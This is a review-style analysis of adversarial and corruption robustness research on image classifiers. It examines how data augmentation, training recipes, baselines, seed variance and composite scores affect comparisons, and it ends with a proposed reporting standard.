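Researchers should fit the temperature on held-out clean images, using the same procedure for every method, and keep it fixed when they evaluate on corrupted images. Refitting it for each corruption would make the results look better than they would be in use, where nobody knows in advance which corruption will occur. Kireev and colleagues fitted theirs on the clean test images, and CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of those same images. This probably made little difference because there was only one number to fit, but a separate validation set would avoid the overlap.

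## What clean-data training and data augmentation change

At the usual perturbation limits, networks trained without adversarial examples have an adversarial accuracy of about zero, whatever augmentation they use. Augmentation might still make their failures rarer, farther from the original input or harder to find. Training on random noise, for example, considerably raises accuracy under random perturbations without raising accuracy under AutoAttack. For the more common augmentations, most of the evidence comes from attacks with much smaller perturbation limits and from adversarial sparsity, which measures how far an attacker must search from a random perturbation.

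### Sparsity of augmented networks

Olivier and Raj trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation and no adversarial examples. For four of the five, they trained one network with every image augmented and another with half of the images augmented. All the networks had 0% adversarial accuracy at the usual perturbation limits of 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | L2 sparsity | L2, half of the images | L∞ sparsity | L∞, half of the images |
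|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 0.180 | – | 56.8 | – |
| Crop and resize | 93.7 | 0.225 | – | 64.0 | – |
| Cutout | 94.16 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| CutMix | 94.58 | 0.185 | 0.202 | 50.8 | 57.0 |
| Mixup | 93.75 | 0.157 | 0.202 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| RICAP | 92.2 | 0.272 | 0.253 | 105 | 83.6 |

Olivier and Raj conclude that every augmentation except CutMix raises sparsity in both norms, but in their table, mixup on every image lowers L2 sparsity from 0.180 to 0.157.

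RICAP, which tiles crops from four images into one, has by far the largest effect, raising L2 sparsity by half and L∞ sparsity by 85%. Adversarial training with PGD on the same architecture reaches an L2 sparsity of 0.553 and an L∞ sparsity of 277, so RICAP's gain is about a quarter as large in L2 and a fifth as large in L∞.

Sparsity varies a lot from image to image. If the variation is similar for all these networks, the choice of test images could explain a difference of about 0.013 in L2 or 5 coordinates in L∞ between two of them. The gains from cropping and RICAP are larger than this, but the L2 gain from full CutMix (0.005) is not. Even if the averages include misclassified images, whose sparsity is close to zero, higher clean accuracy would account for only about a quarter of the L2 gain from cropping and a tenth of the gain from RICAP.

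Olivier and Raj report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much two networks trained in the same way would differ. Seven of the ten networks' clean accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that they were measured on about 240 test images. Their margin of error would then be about 3 percentage points.

### Cropping as the real baseline

The table compares each augmentation with no augmentation, but the networks in the last four rows were probably trained with cropping as well. Olivier and Raj say that most of their adversarially trained networks used at least crop and resize, but not whether the networks in this table did too.

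The networks trained with augmentation on half of the images help test whether the right baseline is no augmentation or cropping. If an augmentation's effect is roughly proportional to the share of images augmented, the half-strength result should lie midway between the baseline and the full-strength result. For CutMix in L∞, the midpoint is 53.8 if the baseline is no augmentation and 57.4 if it is cropping, and the measured value is 57.0. In both norms and for all four augmentations, the half-strength result is closer to the midpoint calculated from cropping.

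Measured from the cropping baseline, the effects look quite different:

| Augmentation on every image | Change in L2 sparsity | Change in L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.000 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.040 | −13.2 |
| Mixup | −0.068 | +7.1 |
| RICAP | +0.047 | +41.0 |

Only RICAP improves on cropping in both norms. CutMix lowers sparsity in both. Because cutout makes no real difference, the cropping network and the two cutout networks can roughly stand in for repeated runs. All three have an L2 sparsity of 0.225, and their L∞ sparsities lie between 62.2 and 64.0, so the variation between training runs may well be small.

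Mixup moves the two sparsities in opposite directions. In a linear model, this can happen if training concentrates the gradient in fewer pixels. The gradient's L1 norm, on which the L∞ margin depends, then shrinks relative to its L2 norm, so the L∞ margin can grow while the L2 margin shrinks. Measuring both norms would show whether mixup concentrates the gradient in this way.

### Augmentation under small attacks

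Another way to avoid the floor effect is to reduce ε until undefended networks score above zero. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) used PGD with limits of 0.1 in L2 and 1/255 in L∞, chosen to be just large enough to show differences between networks. They wanted to know whether newer augmentations produce the benefits that earlier papers had attributed to them. Those papers had combined each new method with classical augmentation and mostly tested a single augmentation probability, the chance that the method alters a given training image.

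They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five newer methods, each alone and combined with classical augmentation (rotation, horizontal flips and colour changes). They used ten augmentation probabilities from 10% to 100% and averaged three training runs for each setting. Two of the methods don't appear in the sparsity comparison: manifold mixup, which blends the network's internal features as well as the labels, and extra images from a diffusion model, which they tested only on CIFAR-10.

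The next table gives their summary of the results. Every entry is relative to training without augmentation, and robustness means accuracy under the small PGD attacks.

| Method | Robustness, alone | Clean accuracy, alone | Robustness, with classical | Clean accuracy, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical only | – | – | Large gain | Large gain |
| Mixup | Large loss | Small loss | Small gain | Large gain |
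| Manifold mixup | Large loss | Large gain | Small gain | Large gain |
| CutMix | Large loss | Large gain | Small gain | Large gain |
| Cutout | Small loss | Small gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Generated images | No change | Large loss | Small gain | Small gain |

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation. In their table, however, these methods seem to reduce the benefit of classical augmentation. Classical augmentation alone brings a large gain, but the gain is small when mixup, manifold mixup, CutMix or generated images are added.

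The augmentation probability also affected robustness, especially for mixup and CutMix used alone, where robustness fell as the probability rose. The probability had little effect with cutout. The half-strength sparsity results follow the same pattern for CutMix and cutout.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Olivier and Raj report that augmentation alone increases robustness, but Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues report that several popular augmentations alone reduce it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from their different baselines. Both studies find a benefit from simple geometric changes to the image. If the sparsity networks used cropping, both studies also find that cutout adds almost nothing to this benefit and that CutMix reduces it. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues didn't test RICAP, so their results neither support nor contradict its high sparsity.

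The metrics differ but are related. In a linear model, an L2 sparsity of 0.180 at ε = 0.5 corresponds to a typical margin of 0.09, and the 0.225 for cropping corresponds to a margin of 0.11. An attack limit of 0.1 lies between these margins, so the attack should break clearly more images on the first network than on the one with cropping.

The two studies' results for mixup differ in the L∞ norm. In one, mixup raises sparsity by 7 coordinates over cropping, but in the other it lowers accuracy under the 1/255 attack compared with classical augmentation alone. Both results could be correct, because an average can rise while fewer images pass a particular threshold. The sparsity result also comes from a single network, and the two studies used different classical augmentations.

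Masked gradients could explain part of the loss of robustness that Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found. The network trained without augmentation may be so confident that PGD overestimates its robustness. Mixed labels discourage such confidence, and only the three methods that use them (mixup, manifold mixup and CutMix) greatly reduce measured robustness. Cutout keeps the original labels and reduces it only slightly. Some of the apparent damage may therefore come from the attack working better, not from shorter margins. An attack unaffected by the scale of the scores would show how much.

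### What roughness adds

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used two further metrics to look for the cause of the losses. One of them, decision-function roughness, is the share of random perturbations of size ε that change the model's prediction. It resembles the failure probability used in probabilistic robustness, but compares each prediction with the model's prediction on the clean image instead of the true label. Networks that were more vulnerable to PGD also had higher roughness.

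They take this correlation as evidence that an irregular decision boundary causes vulnerability. Shorter margins would explain it equally well, because the metric can't distinguish an irregular boundary from one that is close to the images. A random perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.002 towards a given boundary, so it mostly changes predictions for images that are already almost on the boundary. A perfectly flat boundary that passes close to many images would therefore count as rough.

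The other metric, spuriousness, compares augmented images with two altered versions of CIFAR-10. One version keeps the features that a robust network relies on, and the other keeps features that help an ordinary network but mean nothing to people. For each augmented image, the researchers found the nearest neighbour among the other augmented images and 10,000 images from each version.

Mixup and CutMix images were closest to the features that people can't interpret, and classically augmented images were farthest from them. This matches the ranking by robustness, but the comparison covers only a few methods. Blended images also look less natural than rotated ones, which could affect the distances for reasons unrelated to robustness.

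### Modern training recipes

*Beyond Accuracy* reports a much larger gain without adversarial training. It compares 19 ImageNet networks with versions of the same architectures trained under the A1, A2 and A3 recipes of Wightman and colleagues (2021). The recipes change the optimiser and the loss as well as the data augmentation. They differ from one another mainly in training length, with 600, 300 and 100 passes through the training data respectively.

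In the next table, every column after clean accuracy gives accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. The FGSM and PGD column gives the geometric mean of the results for the two attacks at 8/255. The last column covers sketches, silhouettes, stylised pictures and similar images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack | ImageNet-C | Other image styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual supervised training | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
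| A3 (100 epochs) | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| A2 (300 epochs) | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| A1 (600 epochs) | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Under FGSM and PGD, the A1 networks appear almost as robust as the adversarially trained networks in the same study, which score 0.52 but use a different set of architectures. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that better training moved the decision boundaries farther from the images. Under AutoAttack, nearly all of the gain disappears, and so does the apparent advantage of longer training. The remaining gain of 0.02 is statistically significant but very small.

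This is strong evidence that PGD missed many failures. A geometric mean of 0.47 requires accuracy under PGD to be at least 0.22 of clean accuracy, even if FGSM caused no errors, while AutoAttack leaves only 0.05.

The AutoAttack test probably used a smaller perturbation limit than the FGSM and PGD tests. The adversarially trained networks score 0.68 under AutoAttack and 0.52 under FGSM and PGD, although AutoAttack normally finds more failures at the same limit. If the limit was smaller, the A1 result is even further from showing real robustness at 8/255.

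Masked gradients are the likely cause, as they probably were for the simple margin method that Brooks and colleagues tested. Ten steps of PGD may also have been too few. The A1 networks' margins may still have grown, but too little to show at this limit.

Under AutoAttack, the A1–A3 networks still score significantly higher than the others, but the effect is much smaller, falling from 0.35 to 0.02 for A1. *Beyond Accuracy* says its conclusions barely change with this attack, which is true of the effect's direction but not its size.

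### The fall on ImageNet-C

The fall in corruption accuracy from 0.50 to 0.06 is probably a measurement error. It would mean that the A1 networks classify only about 5% of corrupted images correctly. Some of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as changes in brightness, usually reduce accuracy only slightly. If the networks kept 60% accuracy under brightness changes, that would contribute 4 points to the average. To average only 5%, they would then have to misclassify nearly every image under the other 14 corruptions, even at the lowest severity.

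The last column of the table makes this harder to believe, because a network that keeps 31% of its accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles should keep more than 6% on photographs with slight blur or compression.

Other measurements also suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues found that a modern training recipe lowered the mean corruption error of ResNet-50 by 10.2 points. Judging by the plain error rate that Mintun and colleagues measured for a standard ResNet-50, the modern version gets about half of the corrupted images right. The recipe may not be identical to A1, but its clean accuracy is similar (80.7%), and the gap between 50% and 5% is too large for a small difference in training to explain.

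The same study gives a plausible score for an ordinary ResNet-50, which keeps 0.51 of its accuracy on ImageNet-C. The fault may therefore affect only some groups of models, for example because of how the software prepares corrupted images for them. The study's own explanation is that the recipes overfit to the training distribution. Someone should rerun a few of the A1 networks on ImageNet-C and check the results for each corruption before accepting that explanation.

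### Augmentation combined with adversarial training

An augmentation that helps a network trained on clean data doesn't necessarily help an adversarially trained one. Olivier and Raj point out that in standard training, RICAP gives the highest sparsity and CutMix the lowest in L∞, but in adversarial training experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), CutMix was the best augmentation for robustness and RICAP the worst.

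Standard training includes no harmful perturbations, so an augmentation can help by incidentally moving the boundary away from the images. Adversarial training already moves the boundary directly, but it often overfits, and the network learns to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. To help with this, an augmentation must make the training images more varied without making the task too hard, and high sparsity in standard training doesn't show that it can. RICAP may be too hard to learn from when an attacker also perturbs the image, since each image contains parts of four objects. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

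Whether data augmentation improves robustness also depends on the rest of the training procedure. Rice and colleagues (2020) found that augmentation did not improve the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Rebuffi and colleagues got it to help by adding weight averaging, in which the network is evaluated with a running average of its weights during training instead of only the final weights.

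This may also explain why later papers describe Rebuffi's results differently. Olivier and Raj call CutMix the best augmentation for adversarial training, while Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues say it had no effect on robustness in Rebuffi's paper. Both descriptions could be accurate if one refers to training with weight averaging and the other to training without it.

Olivier and Raj think RICAP could overtake CutMix in adversarial training if researchers removed the interference between the two kinds of training. They are guessing from RICAP's sparsity in standard training. RICAP came last in the only direct comparison they cite, which is a reason to doubt the guess.

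Their own results for PGD training show that ordinary augmentation can help. All figures except sparsity are percentages.

| PGD training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial as a share of clean | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, no augmentation | 82.8 | 60.2 | 72.7 | 0.532 |
| L2, with augmentation | 88.8 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 0.553 |
| L∞, no augmentation | 73.96 | 43.02 | 58.2 | 273 |
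| L∞, with augmentation | 80.97 | 47.19 | 58.3 | 277 |

Augmentation raises adversarial accuracy by 7.1 points in L2 and 4.2 in L∞. The L∞ gain could come entirely from classifying more images correctly before the attack, because the share of correctly classified images that survive it is practically the same with and without augmentation. In standard training, by contrast, cropping raises sparsity by more than its effect on clean accuracy can explain.

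### A case where the best augmentation depends on the measure

All these results come from photographs of everyday objects. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AGVBench*, tested 30 augmentation and label-softening methods on vein recognition, which identifies people from infrared images of the blood vessels in a palm or finger. They used five datasets and seven network architectures, and measured accuracy, calibration, and robustness to corruption, occlusion and attack.

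Methods that mix several images generally gave the best recognition, but models trained with them were often poorly calibrated and vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Choosing an augmentation by clean accuracy alone would therefore often produce a less secure model, which matters in a system that controls access. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found the same vulnerability with mixup and CutMix when they were used without classical augmentation.

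The poor calibration shows that mixed labels do not always improve calibration. If mixup raises accuracy by more than 20 points and also keeps confidence low, the network can easily become under-confident.

The next table shows identification accuracy, in percent, on VERA220, a palm-vein dataset. FVRASNet is a network designed for vein recognition.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | FVRASNet |
|---|---|---|
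| None | 71.45 | 59.73 |
| Flip | 67.55 | 51.09 |
| Rotation | 63.27 | 50.55 |
| Cutout | 70.55 | 52.82 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.36 | 57.64 |
| RICAP | 78.64 | 40.82 |
| CutMix | 84.73 | 51.64 |
| Mixup | 95.27 | 80.73 |

Flips and rotation lower accuracy on both networks, although the same kinds of change improved both accuracy and robustness on CIFAR. Li and colleagues suggest that strong geometric changes misalign the vein patterns or cut off parts of them. RICAP gains 7 points on ResNet-18 but loses 19 on FVRASNet. An augmentation's effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is therefore weak evidence about its effect on other kinds of image, or even on another network with the same images.

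Augmentation can also improve identification slightly while making verification much worse. On AMPVNet, another vein-recognition network, an augmentation called YOCO raises identification accuracy from 74.00% to 74.55%. But when the system may wrongly accept only one impostor in 10,000, YOCO reduces the share of genuine users accepted from 57.18% to 34.18%. Identification accuracy depends only on which person gets the highest score, while verification also needs scores that separate genuine users from impostors at one common threshold.

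### Wider margins, smoother outputs or masked gradients

Higher sparsity or better accuracy under PGD can have several causes, of which wider margins would be the most useful. In a linear model, RICAP's L2 sparsity of 0.272 corresponds to a typical margin of 0.13, compared with 0.11 for cropping and 0.09 for no augmentation. A minimum-norm attack on the three networks would test this prediction directly. If the margins were the same for all three, the higher sparsity would have to come from the shape of the failure regions or from a weakness in the confined PGD search.

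Researchers often say that augmentation makes a network's outputs smoother, meaning that its scores change more slowly as the image changes. This helps only if the output margin shrinks by a smaller proportion than the gradient. If mixed labels cut an image's output margin from 8 to 4 and also halve the size of the gradient, the estimated distance to the boundary stays the same. Reporting the gradient alone would make the network look more robust than it is, so the evaluation should include margin slack, which is the output margin divided by the drop that the gradient predicts.

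Masked gradients would raise measured sparsity without making the network safer. PGD broke every image when it could search the whole allowed region, so the augmented networks' gradients were at least somewhat useful, but it could still fail more often inside the small regions that determine sparsity. Repeating the sparsity search with AutoAttack's scale-free loss, and with a random search confined to the same regions, would show whether this happens. If the gain in sparsity shrinks under either attack, it is at least partly due to masking.

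Masking probably explains most of the apparent gain from the A1–A3 recipes. The gain from classical augmentation most likely comes from wider margins, because it appears in two studies with different metrics, and one of the studies included repeated training runs. Masking in the unaugmented baseline would make that gain look smaller.

RICAP's effect is larger, and the half-strength result is where we would expect it if the effect were real, but the evidence comes from two networks trained in one study. To test whether RICAP really increases the margins, one could train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times with cropping alone and several times with RICAP, then run a minimum-norm attack on each network. This would take little computation.

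## How to compare training methods fairly

Networks trained by different methods often differ in other ways, such as size, data augmentation or training length, and any of these can change robustness. To attribute a gain to the training method, researchers need a matched control, which is a second network trained by a different method but with the same architecture, training data, augmentation and training length. They also need to choose the final checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) by the same rule for both networks.

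### One regulariser under three kinds of augmentation

An experiment in *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) shows how much the augmentation matters. TASER is a regulariser that researchers can add to other training methods. It uses a diffusion model of CIFAR-10 images to estimate the direction that would make an image more typical of the dataset. It then adds the output margin's rate of change in that direction to a measure of how strongly the margin curves around the image, and penalises the square of the sum. This is meant to make the network less sensitive to changes that lead away from realistic images.

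Kozyra and Reinert trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES, with and without TASER, and varied only the augmentation. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack perturbations limited to 8/255 in L∞.

| Augmentation | Clean, TRADES | Clean, with TASER | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, with TASER | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 65.9 | 22.0 | 29.4 | +7.4 |
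| Horizontal flips | 72.3 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 | +1.3 |
| Flips and padded crops | 74.1 | 61.9 | 34.4 | 25.7 | −8.7 |

Ordinary augmentation alone adds 12.4 points to TRADES, more than TASER adds in its best case. A paper with only the first row would report a gain of 7.4 points, and one with only the last row would report a loss of 8.7, even though both used matched controls. An unmatched comparison can mislead even more. TASER with flips scores 8.0 points higher than TRADES without augmentation, but flips alone account for 6.7 of those points.

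The last row matters most to anyone choosing a method, because TRADES with full augmentation and no TASER is the best of the six networks on both measures. A new method should therefore be compared with the strongest version of the old one.

Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the diffusion model's estimates may not suit augmented images, though their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. If TASER and augmentation both reduce overfitting, each may add little to the other. That could explain a smaller gain, but not a loss of 12.2 points of clean accuracy. A weaker penalty might have worked better with augmentation, so a fair test would tune the penalty separately for each kind of augmentation and tune the baseline just as much.

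TASER also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a network trained only on clean images from 0 to 10.6% at 8/255, which is rare for clean-data training. But the network was trained without augmentation and started from a clean accuracy of only 77.9%, about 17 points below that of the same architecture in PRBench. Kozyra and Reinert varied the augmentation only for TRADES, so it is unknown whether this gain would hold in a better-trained network.

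### Weak baselines

Even with full augmentation, the TRADES baseline in this experiment is weak. PRBench reports 48.99% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES with the same architecture and dataset, which is 14.6 points higher. Some of the gap could come from settings unrelated to the method under test.

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined the code of dozens of adversarial training methods and found that their basic settings differed widely. A slightly different weight decay (a setting that shrinks the network's weights during training) could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, which is larger than the improvement many new methods claim.

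Checkpoint selection can also affect the comparison, because adversarially trained networks often overfit late in training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice et al., 2020) reports that stopping earlier raised a CIFAR-10 network's adversarial accuracy from 68.9% to 71.6% at an L2 perturbation limit of 0.5. It also reports that early stopping made the original PGD training about as robust as almost all the newer methods presented as improvements on it.

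If researchers keep the best checkpoint of a new method but the last checkpoint of the baseline, they may credit the method with a gain of 2.7 points that comes from early stopping. They should choose checkpoints using separate validation images, because a checkpoint picked from many for its test score will look better than it is.

Each update takes much longer in adversarial training than in standard training, so the same number of updates requires more computation. Giving standard training extra updates to make up the difference may also be unfair, because longer training can help one method and harm another. The simplest solution is to match the number of passes through the data, report how long each method took, and check whether the faster method improves with longer training.

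### How much results vary between training runs

A network starts from random weights and sees its training images in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks.

Adversarial accuracy usually varies little between repeated runs of the same method. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), five runs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 scored between 52.28% and 52.80% under 100-step PGD, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The paper's own method averaged 54.91%, a gain of 2.3 points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. For attacks that change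 only a few pixels, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.7 points over three runs.

The attack itself adds very little variation. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four fixed networks and got nearly identical results. Repeating the attack therefore doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, which requires repeating the training.

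These figures show how large a difference must be to count. If two methods have the same standard deviation s and researchers train n networks with each, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages is

t · s · √(2/n),

where t depends on the number of runs (2.78 for three runs of each method, 2.31 for five and 2.10 for ten). The next table gives this margin in percentage points for three values of s. The middle value is the one that Siedel and colleagues measured for corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first row assumes that s is already known from earlier experiments.

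| Runs per method | s = 0.2 | s = 0.43 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With one run each and s = 0.2, the 2.7-point gap between TRADES and PGD training in PRBench is probably real, while the 0.8-point gap between KL-PGD and AT-PR is borderline.

The choice of test images adds further uncertainty. If only one of two networks withstands the attack on 10% of the images, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy under attack is about 0.6 points with 10,000 test images and 2 points with 1,000. Using the same images for every network helps reduce this uncertainty. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found in tests on MNIST with five seeds that distances to the decision boundary varied less between seeds than between images.

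In the TASER experiment, the gain of 1.3 points with flips could easily be due to chance. Kozyra and Reinert trained TRADES without augmentation for two separate comparisons, and it scored 22.0% in one and 18.9% in the other. The lower score was probably measured on only 1,000 test images, since every AutoAttack score in that comparison is a multiple of 0.1. The gap of 3.1 points between two nominally identical set-ups is still a reason to distrust small differences. The changes of +7.4 and −8.7 points are large enough to be convincing.

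Some robustness measures vary far more across seeds than clean accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST whose clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. At ε = 0.007, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness that they surveyed gave confidence intervals, and the largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points.

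Much of this spread comes from measuring at a single ε where the curve is steep. The average falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to shifting the curve by about 0.001, or 14% of ε. Comparing whole curves would show that the ten networks' certified distances differ moderately.

The verifier had five minutes per image, so some networks may have been harder to verify without being less robust. The networks were also trained in the ordinary way, while the surveyed papers present methods meant to improve certified robustness, so the results in those papers may vary less. Le and Cao's demand for confidence intervals is still reasonable, because without them readers can't tell how much the results vary.

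Methods can also differ in how much their results vary between runs, so comparing them on a single run can give the wrong ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper from another field, compares two ways of making a published model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In the first of three runs, RepNoise had the better (lower) harmfulness score, at 15.74 compared with 27.47 for BECON. In the other two, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed near 24.6.

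Comparing methods by their best runs favors those with unstable results, because the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Le and Cao also split their test images in half to see whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.96 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on photographs of the surface of Mars, where a seed's accuracy on one half was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the other.

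### How the choice of models shapes the conclusion

Many comparisons use published networks instead of training new ones. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Hesse and colleagues, measures 326 ImageNet models on nine quality dimensions: clean accuracy, adversarial robustness, corruption robustness, robustness to other image styles, calibration error, class balance, object focus, shape bias and number of parameters. When the study compares ways of training, it includes only architectures for which it has a model trained in each way.

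It found 11 architectures with both a standard and an adversarially trained version. The next table gives the averages, leaving out calibration and the number of parameters, which is the same for both versions. "Relative" means as a share of clean accuracy. Class balance is higher when accuracy and confidence are similar across classes. Object focus is higher when predictions depend less on the background, and shape bias is higher when the network relies more on shape than on texture.

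| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | below 0.05 |
| Relative accuracy under FGSM and PGD | 0.12 | 0.52 | below 0.05 |
| Relative accuracy on corrupted images | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.2 or more |
| Relative accuracy on other image styles | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.2 or more |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.2 or more |
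| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | below 0.05 |

*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that adversarial training improves robustness to other image styles, but a difference of 0.03 with a high p-value is weak support. The gain also depends on dividing by clean accuracy. Multiplying the average relative accuracy by the average clean accuracy gives an accuracy on other styles of about 49% for the standard networks and 47% for the adversarially trained ones. On corrupted images, the drop of 0.04 in relative accuracy becomes a drop of about 8 percentage points in accuracy, from 54% to 46%.

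Within the matched pairs, adversarial training raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy. Across all 326 models, however, adversarial robustness and clean accuracy have a positive rank correlation. These results can both be true because networks with more parameters tend to score higher on both measures, which can hide the trade-off that appears when only the training method changes. The pairs are better evidence about the effect of training, since the correlation also depends on which models happen to be available.

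Across the full set, adversarial robustness has no significant rank correlation with corruption robustness or calibration error. This result also depends on which models are included. Up to 57 of the 326 models are A1–A3 networks, whose PGD scores are probably too high and whose ImageNet-C scores are probably too low. These errors would lower the correlation with corruption robustness. Recalculating it without those networks would show whether the correlation is positive among the remaining models.

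Standard networks, the baseline, have an average relative accuracy under attack of 0.07 in one of the study's matched sets and 0.20 in another, because the sets contain different architectures. Comparing training methods from different sets can therefore be very misleading.

### Combined scores

A user who has to pick one model may want a single number. *Beyond Accuracy* rejects a plain average because its dimensions have very different scales. It also rejects average ranks, which ignore the size of the differences and change when new models appear. Its own score, QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy), measures how far a model is from the average model:

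QUBA = (1 / Σ wᵢ) · Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the model's score on dimension i and wᵢ is that dimension's weight. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ are calculated from the 326 models, excluding the top and bottom 10%. Calibration error and the number of parameters count negatively.

By default, the QUBA score uses a weight of 1/3 for each of the three kinds of robustness, 1/2 each for object focus and shape bias, and 1 for each of the other four dimensions. One standard deviation in the number of parameters therefore counts three times as much as one in adversarial robustness. The top model, EVA02-B/14, scores 1.08 but keeps only 21% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Someone worried about attackers would need different weights, which the formula allows.

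Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations from five random samples of 100 models. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. The score is therefore stable under resampling of this collection, but the test doesn't show that it would be stable with a different collection or different weights.

The composite score in PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, uses min–max scaling, which gives the worst model on each metric a 0 and the best a 1:

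scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

With this method, adding or replacing a third model can reverse the ranking of the other two. In an invented example with two equally weighted metrics, model A scores 50 and 90, and model B scores 40 and 94.

| Model | Raw scores | Combined score, third model at 0 and 80 | Combined score, third model at 39 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
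| A | 50 and 90 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| B | 40 and 94 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

With the first version of the third model, scores on the first metric span 50 points, so A's 10-point lead scales to only 0.2. Scores on the second metric span 14 points, so B's 4-point lead scales to 0.29. With the other version, the ranges are 11 and 44 points, and A's lead outweighs B's, even though A's and B's own scores are the same in both cases.

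Dividing by standard deviations doesn't prevent this if researchers recalculate them for each new set of models. In the example, B would again lead in the first case and A in the second. QUBA avoids the problem by keeping its means and standard deviations fixed. Min–max scaling could do the same with fixed endpoints, such as 0 and 100. Researchers would still have to use their judgement to choose the weights.

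If one method is at least as good as another on every measure and better on some, it ranks higher however the measures are weighted. In PRBench's ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, noise training beats CVaR in this way. For A and B, the raw scores show a trade-off that a combined score would hide.

### A short reporting standard

These cases suggest six things that a comparison of training methods should report, besides the settings that it matched:

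1. The robustness curve for each norm, from ε = 0 to the limit at which all the compared networks fail. Scionis and colleagues argue that this curve should be the main tool of robustness evaluation. For clean-data training, it needs several points below 8/255.
2. Attack results at increasing strength, until a further increase changes the scores by much less than the difference between the methods. Huang and colleagues saw one encoder's survival collapse between 10 and 200 steps of PGD, and even 200 steps may be too few. In a test on five encoders, 500 steps broke 27.9% of the images that had survived 200 steps despite high shortfall and drift.
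3. The images behind each percentage, since the ranking of PGD training in PRBench depends on whether the average includes images that the network misclassifies without noise.
4. Raw scores next to every relative or combined score, so that readers can undo the division or choose their own weights.
5. Calibration error before and after temperature scaling, with the exact metric and set of models, because a change in both may have reversed the apparent effect of adversarial training on calibration.
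6. The number of training runs, with the average and standard deviation of each measure.

Small networks train quickly enough to make repeated runs practical. In PRBench, PGD training of ResNet-18 takes about 30 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, so five runs of 200 passes would take a little over eight hours. For large ImageNet models, researchers could repeat the runs on a smaller network and use the spread in its results as a rough guide to the large model's spread.

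### The risk of picking a flattering metric

A longer list of metrics gives authors more chances to find one that favours their method. If they test a method that has no effect, using ten independent metrics and two-sided tests at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one metric shows a significant improvement is about 22%. Robustness metrics are often related, which lowers this chance, but authors can also choose among norms, perturbation limits and noise distributions.

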